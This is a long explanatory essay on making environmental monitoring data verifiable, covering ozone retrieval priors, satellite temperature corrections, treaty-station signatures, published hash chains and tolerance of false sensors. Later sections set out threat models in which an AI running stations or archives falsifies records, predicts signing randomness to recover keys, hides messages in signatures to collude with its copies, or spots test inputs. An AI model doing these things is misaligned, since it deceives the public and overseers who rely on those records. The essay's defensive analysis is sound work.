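Dobson's ground instrument measures light coming straight from the Sun, so its formula gives the ozone column almost directly. A satellite measures sunlight scattered back from many heights, and the light it receives depends on where the ozone is as well as how much there is. Very different vertical ozone profiles can produce nearly the same light.

Suppose the atmosphere had only two layers, containing a and b units of ozone, and the satellite had two channels, one responding to a + b and the other to a + 1.05b. If a is 100 and b is 200, the channels should read 300 and 310. If the second channel mistakenly reads 315, solving the two equations gives a = 0 and b = 300, so an error of less than 2 percent makes all the ozone appear to be in one layer. Real retrievals have many more layers and the same weakness. Bhartia and McPeters (2018), in *The discovery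 of the Antarctic Ozone Hole*, recall that Carleton Mateer showed this instability in the 1960s, and that the remedy was to start from profiles that balloons and other instruments had already measured.

Those profiles are the prior. For a single quantity, the retrieval combines prior and measurement with the rule that weather centres use in assimilation. With x_b for the prior value, y for the value the measurement alone would give, and s_b and s_y for their uncertainties, the result is

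x = x_b + K(y − x_b), with K = s_b² / (s_b² + s_y²)

Scientists who estimate emissions from measured concentrations use the same update, often with a country's own reported emissions as the prior.

In an invented example, the prior estimate for total ozone is 300 Dobson units and the instrument measures 180, with an uncertainty of 20. If the prior uncertainty is also 20, the weight given to the measurement, K, is one half and the result is 240. If someone tightens the prior uncertainty to 10, K falls to one fifth and the result is 276, so the published loss is 24 units even though the instrument measured a loss of 120.

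The stated uncertainty equals s_b√(1 − K), which is 14 units in the first case and 9 in the second, so the result further from the measurement has the narrower error bar. Averaging doesn't bring the result closer to the measurements, because a thousand readings of 180, each processed with the same tight prior, still average 276. A decline of 10 units per decade in the measurements would appear as 2 per decade in the record.

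A tight prior can be chosen in good faith, since over most of the world a reading of 180 is more likely to be a fault than a hole in the ozone layer. The tightening can also be detected, because it makes the gap between measurement and prior look more surprising. The expected spread of that gap is √(s_b² + s_y²), so a gap of 120 units is 4.2 spreads with the looser prior and 5.4 with the tighter one. An analyst who sees such gaps day after day should begin to doubt the prior. But if the software rejects everything beyond five spreads, tightening the prior causes it to discard the reading, and the result goes back to 300.

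Anyone who knows x_b and K can undo the damping with y = x_b + (x − x_b)/K, which here gives 300 − 24/0.2 = 180. Retrieval teams often publish a many-variable version of K, called the averaging kernel, with their results. The correction works only if the operator publishes the K that the software actually used.

### The ozone hole in NASA's data

NASA's software never threw out the first satellite measurements of the ozone hole, according to Richard McPeters, who headed the agency's Ozone Processing Team. In the popular story, the software rejected them as errors, and NASA learned of the hole only when British scientists reported it from the ground. The mathematician Friedrich Pukelsheim tried to trace this story and published NASA's reply in *Robustness of Statistical Gossip and the Antarctic Ozone Hole* (1990). In that reply, McPeters wrote that the story came from a colleague's mistaken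 answer in a television interview.

The Nimbus-7 satellite, launched in 1978, carried an instrument that made about 50 million ozone measurements a year. The processing software flagged values below 180 Dobson units as possibly wrong. Bhartia and McPeters explain that the software estimated ozone using 21 standard profiles, whose totals ranged from 200 to 650 units, and could not reliably process readings far outside that range. The threshold was reasonable at the time because nobody had reported a reliable measurement below 180 units before 1983.

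Processing ran about nine months late, so the team didn't reach the October 1983 data until June 1984. By Bhartia and McPeters' account, staff found the problem within hours and analysed it within days. They first suspected the instrument, which was years past its one-year design life. Then they compared its data with those from the ground station at the South Pole, a reference they had long trusted. The station had reported about 300 units where the satellite had measured fewer than 180.

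The station's staff had measured at the wrong wavelengths, and the group responsible later declared the values erroneous and impossible to correct. Until then, the values were persuasive because they looked entirely normal.

Better evidence existed but did not reach the team. In October 1983 Jonathan Shanklin of the British Antarctic Survey had written to NASA about ozone values of around 200 units at Halley, its Antarctic station, and asked whether satellites could confirm them. His letter went to a NASA centre that did not manage the satellite instruments. Halley did not send its data to the world ozone archive either. The station's record went back to 1956. By 1984 the spring ozone layer there was only about two thirds as thick as in earlier decades, according to UKRI's *The story behind the discovery of the ozone hole*.

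The NASA team got its confirmation in October 1984, when the South Pole station sent new data that agreed with the satellite. The team submitted a conference abstract in December. The British paper appeared in *Nature* in May 1985, and that August in Prague, NASA showed its first map of the hole. The team had processed the low values using profiles extrapolated from those for 200 and 250 units. These profiles had the wrong shape in the lower stratosphere, but the resulting maps were close to those later teams made with measured profiles.

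Joseph Farman, who led the British work, was more critical of NASA. He said in an oral history interview that the software had flagged something like 70 percent of the October data and nobody was looking, according to a reader's comment under Gavin Schmidt's *What did NASA know? and when did they know it?* (2017). Schmidt, a climate scientist, concludes that NASA had noticed and that poor communication between groups caused the delay. The claim that staff noticed within hours rests on the team's own recollection. The abstract is firmer evidence because it predates the British paper by five months.

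Farman and McPeters agree on the most important point, that the software kept the readings. If it had deleted them, nobody could have reprocessed them with better profiles. The episode also shows the risk of relying on one outside check. Someone who wanted to discredit a true satellite reading in 1984 could have done so by controlling only the South Pole station and having it report the same values it actually reported.

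### A sinking orbit and a wrong sign

The ozone hole was a sudden drop of more than a hundred Dobson units. Processing can hide a slow trend more easily, because the corrections may be as large as the trend. The satellite record of air temperature is the clearest example.

Since late 1978, American weather satellites have measured microwaves emitted by oxygen in the air, which vary in strength with temperature. John Christy and Roy Spencer of the University of Alabama in Huntsville (UAH) joined the data from successive satellites into one record. For 1979 to 1995, it showed the lower atmosphere cooling by 0.05 °C per decade, while surface thermometers showed warming of 0.13 °C per decade.

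To isolate the lower air, Christy and Spencer combined two views from the same instrument, T = 4T_N − 3T_L, where T_N comes from looking almost straight down and T_L from looking sideways at a slant. But drag had lowered the satellites' orbits by about 20 kilometres over the 17 years. From a lower orbit, the slanting view meets the ground at a steeper angle and passes through less air, so it picks up more radiation from the warmer air below. This added a false warming of 0.052 °C per decade to T_L and only 0.008 °C to T_N. The formula turned that into a false cooling:

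4 × 0.008 − 3 × 0.052 ≈ −0.12 °C per decade

Once researchers corrected for the orbit in 1998, the trend changed from −0.05 to +0.07 °C per decade.

Christy and Spencer then proposed further corrections that largely cancelled the previous correction, as Mears, Schabel and Wentz (2003) recount in *A Reanalysis of the MSU Channel 2 Tropospheric Temperature Record*. Mears and his colleagues, at the company Remote Sensing Systems, used the raw counts from all nine instruments to build a second temperature record of the middle troposphere. They found a warming of 0.097 °C per decade from 1979 to 2001, about 0.09 °C per decade more than Christy and Spencer had found from the same instruments. They traced most of the difference to how each team handled temperature changes in the warm target used to calibrate the instruments.

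Another error, found in 2005, involved the time of day at which the satellites pass overhead. This time also drifts, and as it moves from afternoon towards evening, the satellites record cooler air. The UAH team had corrected for this drift with the wrong sign, according to *Discrepancies between surface and lower troposphere temperature trends resolved*, a summary by the Swiss Academy of Sciences (SCNAT). The team's corrected trend was 0.12 °C per decade, while three other analyses gave between 0.19 and 0.24 °C.

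Competent teams can choose different corrections without making a mistake. Carbon Brief's *Major correction to satellite data shows 140% faster warming since 1998* reports that the Remote Sensing Systems trend for 1979 to 2016 ranged from 0.13 to 0.22 °C per decade depending only on the time-of-day correction used. The group settled on 0.17. UAH's *Global Temperature Report* (2026) gives 0.16 °C per decade since December 1978. Revisions can also lower a trend. In *A NOAA-STAR dataset is born…* (2023), Schmidt notes that reprocessing notably lowered the trend in NOAA's version of the record, which had been the fastest-warming of the three main ones.

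That range matters more for verification than the errors do. An operator who wanted a low figure could pick the correction that gives 0.13 and defend it in peer review. A second team could show that 0.22 was just as defensible, but not that the operator had chosen in bad faith.

### Learned models in conditions they have never met

NASA's software could flag a reading outside its range because someone had specified the range. In a learned retrieval, the training data serve as the prior, and the network will normally return a number for any reading. A network trained on columns from 200 to 650 units might report a true value of 150 as 210 without flagging it. Most of the evidence on how learned models behave in unprecedented conditions comes from weather forecasting.

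In an early test, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured how well three learned models forecast later events that broke the local heat, cold and wind records set from 1979 to 2017 in the ERA5 reanalysis. All three underestimated how often records were broken and by how much, and they did worse the further an event exceeded the old record. Zhang and colleagues concluded that the structure of such models limits their ability to extrapolate beyond their training data.

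*Beyond the record* (Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues, 2026) disputes that conclusion because each of the three models produces a single forecast. Suppose that on some days the high is equally likely to be 38 or 42 °C, at a place where the record is 41. A model trained to minimise squared error forecasts the average, 40, so it never forecasts a record on these days. If researchers look only at the days that reached 42, every forecast is two degrees too low, even though no other single forecast would have a smaller squared error on average across all these days. A forecast that gives a range of outcomes can assign a 50 percent chance to 42, so it needs a different test.

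One study compared four learned ensembles with ECMWF's physics-based one over land in 2022, forecasting two to ten days ahead. Training had ended by 2019 for three of the learned ensembles and in 2021 for the fourth. The study measured the margin by which an event broke the local record for that month, in units of local variability, and its scores penalised both false alarms and missed records. The learned ensembles did better on heat and cold at almost every lead time and margin. Their advantage grew with the margin for heat, partly because the physics-based ensemble forecast extreme records too often, but shrank for wind. Some of the improvement came mainly from cases in which no record was broken.

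*Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat* (2026) reaches a similar result and confirms it against weather station data for models fine-tuned on ECMWF's operational data. The study finds that any limits on extrapolation do not currently make the AI models' forecasts of record heat worse than those of the physics-based ensemble, but it does not rule out such limits.

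Both studies also found that the ranking can depend on which dataset is treated as the truth. When Van Velthoven and colleagues re-examined single forecasts for 2020, changing only the reference dataset could reverse the ranking. *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?* (2026) points out that evaluations with conflicting results have used different data, scores and definitions of an extreme. This is a serious problem for monitoring because the usual reference, ERA5, is itself a reanalysis. If ERA5 understates an extreme, a forecast that understates it equally will score well. Station data are a better test because neither forecasting system produced them.

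The claim that learned models fail on anything new therefore looks too strong, but a record heatwave is a fairly easy test. A temperature new to one town may be ordinary in another town in the training data, and the observations used to start the forecast often already show the unusual weather. The ozone hole, by contrast, came from chemistry that was absent from all earlier ozone data. The learned reanalysis that made very dry air too humid and hurricanes too weak is perhaps a closer guide to how a learned retrieval would handle such a change. Nobody has yet run a comparable test on a total ozone retrieval trained without data from the ozone hole.

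### Telling a faulty reading from a real change

NASA's team had to decide whether a strange value came from a broken instrument or a changed atmosphere. Suhr, Kaltenpoth and Vreeken (2026) automate that decision in *Root Cause Analysis of Measurement and Mechanistic Anomalies*, using a map of which quantities affect which others. A real change in one quantity also changes the quantities it affects, but a faulty reading does not.

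Less ozone lets more ultraviolet light reach the ground. If recorded ozone drops and ultraviolet light stays normal, either the ozone reading is wrong, or ozone really fell and something else kept the light down or made its measurement wrong. The second explanation requires two unusual events, so if each event independently has a probability of one in a hundred, the first explanation starts out about a hundred times as likely. If ultraviolet light rises by the expected amount, a real loss of ozone alone explains both readings.

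The CALI method first estimates the normal relations between the variables. For each odd record, it then compares how well a misrecorded value and a changed mechanism would explain the data, with a penalty for every extra failure. Given the correct map, it ranked 90 percent of the true causes at the top for medium-strength anomalies in data from a laboratory testbed with known causes. CALI did worse when it had to learn the map from the data, and every method did poorly on a second real dataset with weaker anomalies.

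Suhr and colleagues also ran it on 5,000 New York taxi trips. It identified a trip of 9.4 miles in 0.2 minutes as a recording error, since the taxi would have had to go over three times the speed of sound. It correctly classified some odd-looking $52 fares as a real change in how the price was set, since $52 was the flat fare for JFK airport.

Several of the method's limits matter for Earth monitoring. It can't distinguish a faulty reading from a real change, even with unlimited data, if nothing else in the dataset depends on the quantity being measured. An ozone record therefore can't be tested this way without measurements of ultraviolet radiation or another quantity that depends on ozone. The method also assumes that anomalies are rare, but a decline lasting decades would gradually become the normal state. Finally, it assumes that readings don't feed back into the system being measured,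 but in data assimilation a false ozone reading can alter the modelled quantities that an analyst would use to check it.

Preferring the explanation with the fewest failures can also mislead. In the summer of 1984, a faulty satellite would have explained the data with a single failure, but the true explanation required both a real loss of ozone and a mistake at the South Pole. The satellite's normal readings over the rest of the world were evidence against a general fault, but settling the question took new data. An operator can deliberately exploit the same preference by falsifying a second record to match the first.

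### What reprocessing can catch

The temperature and ozone cases both depended on old data that people could reprocess. Three safeguards follow from these cases, and each catches different problems.

The most basic safeguard is to keep the raw data, including rejected readings, along with the calibration and orbit data needed to interpret them. Operators should also publish how many readings the software rejected in each region and month. Farman complained that nobody at NASA had received that figure, and a sudden rise in rejected readings was the first sign of the ozone hole. Schmidt thinks outsiders would spot such a rise quickly today because NASA releases ozone data in near real time. A raw archive exposes changes made after the data entered it, but not a blocked inlet, a false radio signal or an image that a satellite deleted in orbit.

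The second safeguard is to have others repeat the processing, with the same code or with their own. Running the published code on the archived data shows whether it produces the published figure, which would catch someone editing the result by hand. But rerunning UAH's code would have reproduced its wrong sign. To find that kind of error, a second team has to work out the corrections for itself. Even then, the teams usually share some inputs. Mears and colleagues calculated the satellites' heights from separate tracking data because the supplied heights before 1994 were unreliable, but they used NOAA's calibration coefficients for all but one satellite. They tried alternatives and found almost no difference. If copies of one AI model wrote both programs, the programs could also share a mistake or a deliberate bias.

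The third is a repeat retrieval with a different prior, which shows how much of a result comes from the measurement. Changing the prior value changes the result by (1 − K) times as much. In the invented ozone case with the tight prior, lowering the prior value by 100, from 300 to 200, lowers the result by 80, from 276 to 196. An auditor can tell from this that very little of the result comes from the measurement, without knowing the true ozone column.

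A learned retrieval has no separate prior that an auditor can change. The auditor could instead feed the network simulated readings for a column of 150 units and check whether it returns 150, or retrain it on data with a wider range. The first test requires access to the deployed network, and a network built to deceive might detect simulated readings, as Volkswagen's software detected laboratory tests.

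A second retrieval still relies on the instrument's signal being correct. If someone has altered the calibration, both retrievals will give the same wrong value. The same happens if someone replaces the raw counts in the archive before the second team downloads them, so anyone reprocessing old data also needs a way to check that their file is the one the instrument produced.

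## Signed data and what a signature proves

Arms-control engineers spent decades working out how to prove that nobody has changed a reading since the instrument made it. To check that a country isn't testing nuclear weapons underground, other countries want seismometers on its soil. The host country's technicians can get at these instruments, and the host has an obvious reason to replace the record of an explosion with the record of a quiet day. In the late 1970s, the American weapons laboratory Sandia built an unattended seismic station to detect such tests in less than 18 months, according to its report *Verification of Arms Control Treaties*.

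The host also distrusts the station, because the station sends messages to a rival, and encrypted messages could contain anything. The host therefore wants to read every message, while the monitor, which receives the data, wants to be sure that the host can't forge one. Gustavus Simmons's *The Subliminal Channel and Digital Signatures* (1985) explains why a single shared key can't satisfy both. If the host has the key, it can forge messages, and if it gets the key only after each message is sent, it can't read the message beforehand.

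### Hashes and signatures

A hash function turns a file of any length into a short number called a hash. The same file always gives the same hash, and changing a single digit in the file gives a completely different one. SHA-256, a widely used hash function, produces 256 bits, usually written as 64 hexadecimal characters. Nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with a given SHA-256 hash, and trial and error would take about 10⁷⁷ attempts.

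Calculating a hash requires no secret, so a forger can do it too. To show who sent a file, the sender needs a digital signature, which uses a pair of keys. The private key stays inside the sending device, and everyone gets the public key. The device combines the hash with the private key to make the signature, which anyone can check with the public key.

A toy version of the RSA signature scheme shows how this works. The public key is the pair of numbers 33 and 3, the private key is 7, and the hash of today's reading is 5. The device raises 5 to the seventh power, divides by 33 and sends the remainder, 14, as its signature. The receiver raises 14 to the third power, divides by 33 and gets a remainder of 5, which matches the hash. If someone has altered the reading so that its hash is 6, the check fails. A forger needs the private key, and the known way to find it is to split 33 into 3 × 11.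 Splitting 33 is easy, but no existing computer can split the numbers in real keys, which have 600 or more digits.

A forger could also resend data from an uneventful day last week, with its genuine signature. Simmons's *A Natural Taxonomy for Digital Information Authentication Schemes* includes repeating and delaying a message among the changes that authentication has to detect, so devices sign the time and a running number along with the data.

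A valid signature shows that a device or person with the private key signed exactly this file, but not that the reading is true. A monitor with cotton in its inlet would still put valid signatures on its falsely low readings.

### Simmons's chain of signatures

With only one signing device, one party still has to trust another. If the monitor built the device, it may have kept a copy of the private key. It could then sign a record of an explosion that never happened, and the host could not prove its innocence to other countries. *How to insure that data acquired to verify treaty compliance are trustworthy* (Simmons, 1988) presents a solution that joins two or more authentication channels in series, so that each party has to trust only the part it contributed.

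With modern signatures and three parties, it could work like this. The monitor, the host and a neutral country each build a signing unit and generate its keys themselves. A reading m passes through the units one after another:

- the monitor's unit adds s₁, its signature of m
- the host's unit adds s₂, its signature of m and s₁
- the neutral country's unit adds s₃, its signature of m, s₁ and s₂

Everyone has all three public keys, and a record counts as genuine only if all three signatures are valid.

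A forger therefore needs the private keys of the host, the monitor and the neutral country. The host can't invent a quiet day, nor the monitor an explosion, even with one other party's help. A party also can't discredit a true record afterwards by publishing its own private key and claiming that anyone could have forged the data, because a forger would still have needed the other two keys. The units don't encrypt anything, so every party can read the data at any time.

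Simmons explicitly assumed that a working system for acquiring the data exists, and that a deceiver can only manipulate the data themselves, for example by forging, modifying or resending them. This is fairly reasonable for a seismometer at the bottom of a borehole, since a host can hardly stop the ground from shaking during an explosion. It is much less reasonable for an air inlet on a roof. A reading that is already false when it enters the first unit still leaves the chain with three valid signatures.

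### How test-ban stations sign their data

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty opened for signature in 1996 and has not entered into force, but most of its International Monitoring System is already running. The treaty lists 321 stations, which record seismic waves, sound in the oceans and the air, and radioactive particles and gases. *CTBTO* (Coyne, Bobrov and colleagues, 2012), a chapter named after the treaty's organisation in Vienna, describes how the stations protect their data.

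A seismic station sends its data in frames, most covering less than ten seconds. It signs each sensor's channel separately and, in the newer data format, signs the whole frame as well. The frames are numbered in sequence so that the data centre can detect a missing one. The station keeps its private key in tamper-resistant hardware and reports any attempt to interfere with it. It also reports whether the door or lid of the equipment vault is open. Commands from Vienna to the station are also signed.

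These signatures protect the readings, but governments mostly use the list of detected events that the data centre derives from those readings. Software at the centre masks bad stretches of data, and analysts correct the automatic list. Sandia's *Initial CTBT international monitoring system security findings and recommendations* (1996) therefore suggested that two people work together on each list. It also pointed out that national data centres can produce their own lists as long as the signed data are intact. Signatures on habitability readings likewise don't protect the published figures derived from them, but other groups can recalculate those figures if the signed data are intact.

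A treaty with many members also needs public keys, which *Authentication of data for monitoring a comprehensive test ban treaty* (1996) recommended. With one shared secret key, any member who could check a record could also forge one. With public keys, members have to know that a key belongs to the station and not to an impostor. Crawford and Chadwick, in *Experiences of establishing trust in a distributed system*, describe how an unnamed international monitoring organisation dealt with this. A team at the station watched the device generate its keys and sent the public key, signed by the observers, to a key management centre. A minimum number of authorised people there had to approve the key before the centre issued a certificate linking it to the station.

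According to its programme, CTBTO's *Technical Training for PKI Operators for IMS Radionuclide and Waveform Stations*, held in April 2026, taught the people who look after keys at test-ban monitoring stations to generate them, request certificates and install them. States nominate these operators. If a host state's own nominee generates the key pair, the scheme depends on hardware that won't let that person copy the private key.

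Authentication at monitoring stations took time to get working. *Certification of U. S. International Monitoring System Stations*, by Herrington, Rembold and colleagues, reports problems that arose partly because operators and manufacturers had no detailed specifications. Before American stations could join the network, Sandia tested their signing devices in a simulated station, checking physical security, intrusion alarms and software. Its staff then visited the actual stations and checked the wiring against the drawings.

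No treaty obliges the operator of a CO2 station or an Argo float to sign readings at the instrument, and most of these data probably reach their first archive unsigned. The European Union's Copernicus programme publishes a checksum, a kind of hash, with each Sentinel satellite file so that users can detect a damaged download. Because both come from the same source, anyone who can replace the file can probably replace the checksum too. Argo has a better safeguard. It issues monthly snapshots of its archive with permanent identifiers, so anyone can compare today's values with an earlier snapshot. Europe's Galileo satellites now sign their navigation messages, which helps receivers reject forged ones, but a spoofer can still rebroadcast a genuine signal with a delay and shift the position a receiver calculates.

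### When an AI runs the station

If an AI system operates a station and can use the private key freely, a valid signature only shows that the AI sent the value. The signature is more useful if the key sits in a separate chip that the AI can't command, close to where the sensor's voltage becomes a number. The chip signs every value automatically, so people can compare whatever the AI produces from the values with the signed originals. The calibration constants need a dated signature as well.

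*CoCIM Data Authentication* (Brotz, 2019) describes a Sandia sensor unit for arms control that signs all data at the source and numbers every message. Its enclosure destroys the private key if it detects tampering, so an intruder may stop the unit from signing data but can't make it sign false data.

The next question is who generated the key, since whoever did may have kept a copy. The designer of the chip doesn't even need a copy. In the ElGamal scheme, a forerunner of the signature standard that Crawford and Chadwick's organisation chose, the signature of a message m consists of two numbers, x and y, that satisfy

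m = ux + ry (mod p − 1)

Here u is the private key, p is a public prime number, and r is a random number that the chip should choose afresh for each signature and keep secret. "Mod p − 1" means that both sides leave the same remainder when divided by p − 1. Anyone who knows r can normally solve the equation for u. If an AI designed the chip's random number generator so that the AI could predict r, it could work out the private key from a single published signature, and the signatures would still pass every check.

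Someone who knows u can also solve the equation for r. Simmons used this to show that a signer can replace r with a hidden message, which can carry as much information as the open one. Detecting the hidden message is about as hard as breaking the signature scheme. He first thought of such channels as a way to cheat in treaty monitoring, where a station could secretly send home more information than the host had agreed to. If copies of one AI ran many stations and knew each other's keys, they could use the signatures on openly published data to agree on matching false values. Signature schemes that allow only one valid signature per message prevent signers from hiding messages this way.

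An AI with the right to send commands might also replace the keys. *Data Authentication Demonstration for Radionuclide Stations* (1999) reports that Sandia engineers changed a station's key pair by remote command. In the system that Crawford and Chadwick describe, an unauthorised new key has no certificate, so its signatures fail verification at the data centre. The AI would also have to control the certificates or deceive the people who approve them.

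Simmons's chain protects against an AI operator only if the signing units have different makers. If three agencies order their units from the same AI, their three signatures provide no more assurance than one. Crawford and Chadwick similarly concluded that trust in the system came from the many countries, staff and stations involved, all of which were in place before any data were signed. An AI that replaced most of those staff would remove much of what made the signatures credible, so an inspection agreement has to specify which people and institutions hold the keys.

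### Editing a ten-year-old record

A signature does not prove when it was made, and that matters most for old data. Suppose a CO2 station recorded an average of 404 parts per million in 2016 and 428 in 2026, a rise of 2.4 a year. To make the rise look slower, an AI system that now runs the archive adds 6 to every reading from 2016, which raises that year's average to 410 and reduces the rise to 1.8 a year. It leaves the current readings alone because a visiting scientist could check those with a flask of air. It also spreads smaller changes over the neighbouring years to avoid a sudden jump.

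If nobody published hashes of a station's 2016 data, an AI that has the station's old private key can edit the files and sign them with their original dates, and the signatures will be valid. A researcher who downloaded the data years ago will have different values, also with valid signatures. Outsiders can't tell from the two files which is older, and the AI can claim that the researcher's copy lacks a later correction.

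Now assume that the station published a hash every day from the start, calculated from that day's file and the previous day's hash:

Hₜ = hash(Hₜ₋₁, fileₜ)

Libraries in several countries kept the list of published hashes. An auditor recalculates the hashes from the AI's files and compares them with that list. The recalculated hashes stop matching at the first altered day, and none match after that because each hash depends on the one before. The auditor can also test each of the other days separately by starting from the published hash for the day before. The researcher's old files match the list, which shows that they are the original version.

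To escape detection, the AI would have to either find altered files that give the old hashes or change the list in most of the libraries. Finding such files would take more than 10⁵¹ years at a billion billion attempts a second. Pierson and Robertson (2015), in *Authentication Without Secrets*, argue that information meant for everyone is easier to protect than a secret, because an attacker has to steal a secret only once but has to alter most copies of a public list.

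The published list of hashes can't restore the original readings, so someone outside the AI's control also has to keep the files. An AI can still edit a reading in the hours before the station publishes that day's hash. Auditors need to get the list and calculate the hashes without using the AI's software. They can do this because the SHA-256 algorithm is public and short enough for a programmer to implement from scratch.

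Records can still be corrected honestly. Satellite temperature teams have revised theirs many times, with good reason. They can publish each new version with its own hash and leave the raw data and earlier versions in place, so anyone can see what changed and when.

Published hashes may also outlast signatures. John Pollard broke one of the two signature schemes in Simmons's 1985 paper within a week of the conference where Simmons presented it. Large quantum computers would break the signatures in common use today, and Mukhortova and Afonin note in *Methodology For Monitoring the Correctness Of the Transmission Of Data* that only specially designed schemes resist such computers. Someone who broke the 2016 scheme in 2040 could sign any number of false 2016 readings, but none would match a hash that libraries had held since 2016. Hash functions can weaken too, so archives should publish new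 hashes with a newer function before the old one fails.

### Costs, and an AI that built the hardware

Hashing the 6 terabytes of observations that ECMWF receives each day would take only 100 minutes at one gigabyte a second. Signatures take longer, and Mukhortova and Afonin recommend a faster code, based on a shared secret key, for large volumes of data from treaty inspections. That code would be a poor choice for habitability metrics, because the public could check it only with the key, and anyone with the key could forge readings.

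The larger burden is the work signing requires of people. Crawford and Chadwick's project involved at least six contractors around the world, and when they wrote, only a quarter to a third of the stations were sending signed data. Users who understood the system thought it worked but disliked the burden, and those who didn't understand it tended to find the burden excessive. Some underground sensors couldn't produce a standard certificate request, so staff had to read out the sensors' public keys on site. Argo would have to install keys before launching its floats, because nobody can visit them all at sea. Hashing archives takes far less organisation, and an institution can do it without anyone else's agreement.

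The most serious objection is that an AI might have built the instruments and the signing chips. Pierson and Robertson warn that schemes based on secret keys can fail completely if a capable adversary had physical access to the device during manufacture. The objection is correct for new readings, so people would have to make the signing units themselves or examine any they didn't make. According to Los Alamos National Laboratory, in arms control the host certifies the equipment, the monitor authenticates it, and either side has a veto.

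Examiners could take random units apart. If an AI had altered 40 of 200 units and examiners dismantled ten, they would have about a 90 percent chance of picking at least one altered unit. They would also have to recognise the alteration, which is hard in a modern chip. A unit that only converts a voltage to a number and signs it can be much simpler than the computer that processes the data, so people could reasonably insist on building that unit themselves.

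The objection doesn't apply to past data. Most of the records behind today's habitability metrics come from instruments that people built and ran, and the archives holding those records could publish hashes of the raw data now. An AI that later took over the monitoring network could not then change the records without detection, whatever hardware it built. It could still falsify new readings by making them drift slowly from the last genuine value.

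## Independent instruments and shared calibration

An instrument outside an operator's control can reveal that the operator is letting new readings drift from the truth, which a signature can't do. One such instrument is often not enough. In 1984 NASA's satellite and the South Pole station gave conflicting ozone readings, and the two readings alone didn't show which was wrong. A third independent reading would have given a majority. The number of false instruments a network can tolerate can be calculated exactly, and it depends less on the total number of instruments than on how many of them one party can falsify.

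### Three false stations out of seven

Suppose seven stations measure the same CO2 concentration. Four honest stations report 428.0, 428.1, 428.3 and 428.4 parts per million. An AI system controls the other three and reports 400 for each. The average of all seven is 416.1, so the false readings have pulled it down by about 12. The median, which is the middle value when the readings are in order, hardly moves:

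400, 400, 400, **428.0**, 428.1, 428.3, 428.4

The median of seven readings is the fourth from the bottom. If the AI falsifies three of them, the median still lies between the lowest and highest honest readings, whatever the AI reports, because three false readings are too few to leave all four honest ones above the median or all four below it. The median stays within the honest range for any number of stations, as long as fewer than half are false. If the AI takes over a fourth station, it can report 400 from all four and make the median 400.

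The median protects the record only to the extent that honest stations agree. Real stations sample different air, and their readings can differ by several parts per million. Suppose every honest reading is within 2 parts per million of the global value. By falsifying a minority of the readings, the AI could push the median 2 too high in the first year and 2 too low twenty years later. That would hide 4 parts per million, or 0.2 a year out of a rise of about 2.4, so the rise would look slightly slower but would still be visible.

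### Systems that change over time

Readings taken at different times also constrain each other if people know how the system changes. Fawzi, Tabuada and Diggavi (2012), in *Secure estimation and control for cyber-physical systems under adversarial attacks*, worked out how many false sensors such a system can tolerate. They describe it with two equations:

x(t+1) = A x(t)

y(t) = C x(t) + e(t)

The state x is a list of numbers, such as the temperatures of several layers of the ocean. The matrix A describes how the state changes from one step to the next, and C describes what each of the p sensors measures. The readings are y, and e is the falsification, which can be any size for a false sensor and is zero for the others. Up to q sensors are false, and nobody knows which ones.

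Someone who has T rounds of readings can work out the true starting state if and only if, for every z other than zero,

|supp(Cz) ∪ supp(CAz) ∪ … ∪ supp(CA^(T−1)z)| > 2q

Here z is the difference between two possible starting states. Each "supp" is the set of sensors whose honest readings would differ at that step, ∪ combines the sets, and the bars count the sensors. For any two different starting states, more than 2q sensors must each have honest readings that differ at least once during the T rounds.

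To see why, take q = 3 and suppose a warm ocean and a cold one differ on only six sensors. A falsifier could make three of the six report cold values in the warm ocean, or make the other three report warm values in the cold ocean. Both cases produce identical data, so no calculation can tell them apart. If the oceans differ on seven sensors, at least four of these report warm values in the warm ocean, but at most three can do so in the cold one.

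When q = 0, the condition is what engineers call observability, meaning that every difference in the state eventually shows up on at least one sensor. No system can tolerate half or more of its sensors being false. Fawzi and colleagues prove that almost all systems can tolerate the largest whole number below half, which is three for seven sensors, the same as for the median.

"Almost all" here refers to matrices picked at random, but monitoring networks are not picked at random. For example, an ocean might have two layers, with six thermometers at the surface and one in the deep layer. If the layers never exchange heat, a difference in deep temperature affects only the deep thermometer. If that thermometer gives false readings, the deep temperature cannot be recovered, even if the other six are accurate.

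Now let the layers mix, so that each year the surface temperature s moves a tenth of the way towards the deep temperature d, which stays constant:

s(next year) = 0.9 s + 0.1 d

A difference in the deep layer now shows up on all seven thermometers by the second year, and one at the surface shows up on six. The network can tolerate two false thermometers, wherever they are. If the surface is 1.00 °C above normal one year and 0.94 °C above normal the next, the deep layer must be (0.94 − 0.90)/0.1 = 0.4 °C above normal.

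But an error of 0.01 °C in the second surface reading changes that answer by 0.1 °C. The proof assumes that uncorrupted sensors have no noise, and the real deep ocean affects the surface far more slowly than in this example. Most Argo floats turn back at 2,000 metres, so people need more thermometers below that depth to protect a figure for the water there.

Finding the false sensors also takes a lot of computation. The method that tolerates the most false sensors looks for the smallest set that, if false, would explain all the readings, and the number of possible sets roughly doubles with each added sensor. Fawzi and colleagues offer a faster method that minimises the total size of the discrepancies. It works only if no q sensors ever account for half or more of the difference between two states.

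The result also assumes that people know A, which for the Earth means having a climate model that the falsifier did not write. It further assumes that the falsifier stays with the same sensors throughout, which is reasonable if taking over a sensor is slow. Most importantly, people have to know q from a source other than the readings. If one AI system runs all seven stations, q is seven, and no calculation on the readings can help.

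### One gas scale for every station

Stations with different owners can still share an error if they calibrate their instruments against the same standard. For CO2, that standard is the set of primary cylinders that NOAA keeps for the world network. Staff at the World Meteorological Organization's Central Calibration Laboratory look after the cylinders. NOAA Global Monitoring Laboratory's *Behind The Scenes* lists the calibration laboratory among the facilities at NOAA's laboratory in Boulder, Colorado.

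To find the concentration in a primary cylinder, they use a manometer, an apparatus that measures gas pressure. They dry a sample of the air and measure its pressure P_a in a known volume V_a. Next they freeze out the CO2, let it evaporate into a much smaller volume V_c, and measure its pressure P_c. If both measurements take place at the same temperature, and leaving out small corrections because real gases are not ideal,

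CO2 share = (P_c × V_c) / (P_a × V_a)

Suppose six litres of air at 1,000 hectopascals yield enough CO2 to fill ten millilitres at 252 hectopascals. The share of CO2 in the air is (252 × 0.01)/(1,000 × 6), or 420 parts per million. This calculation needs no other gas standard, so any laboratory with a good manometer can repeat it.

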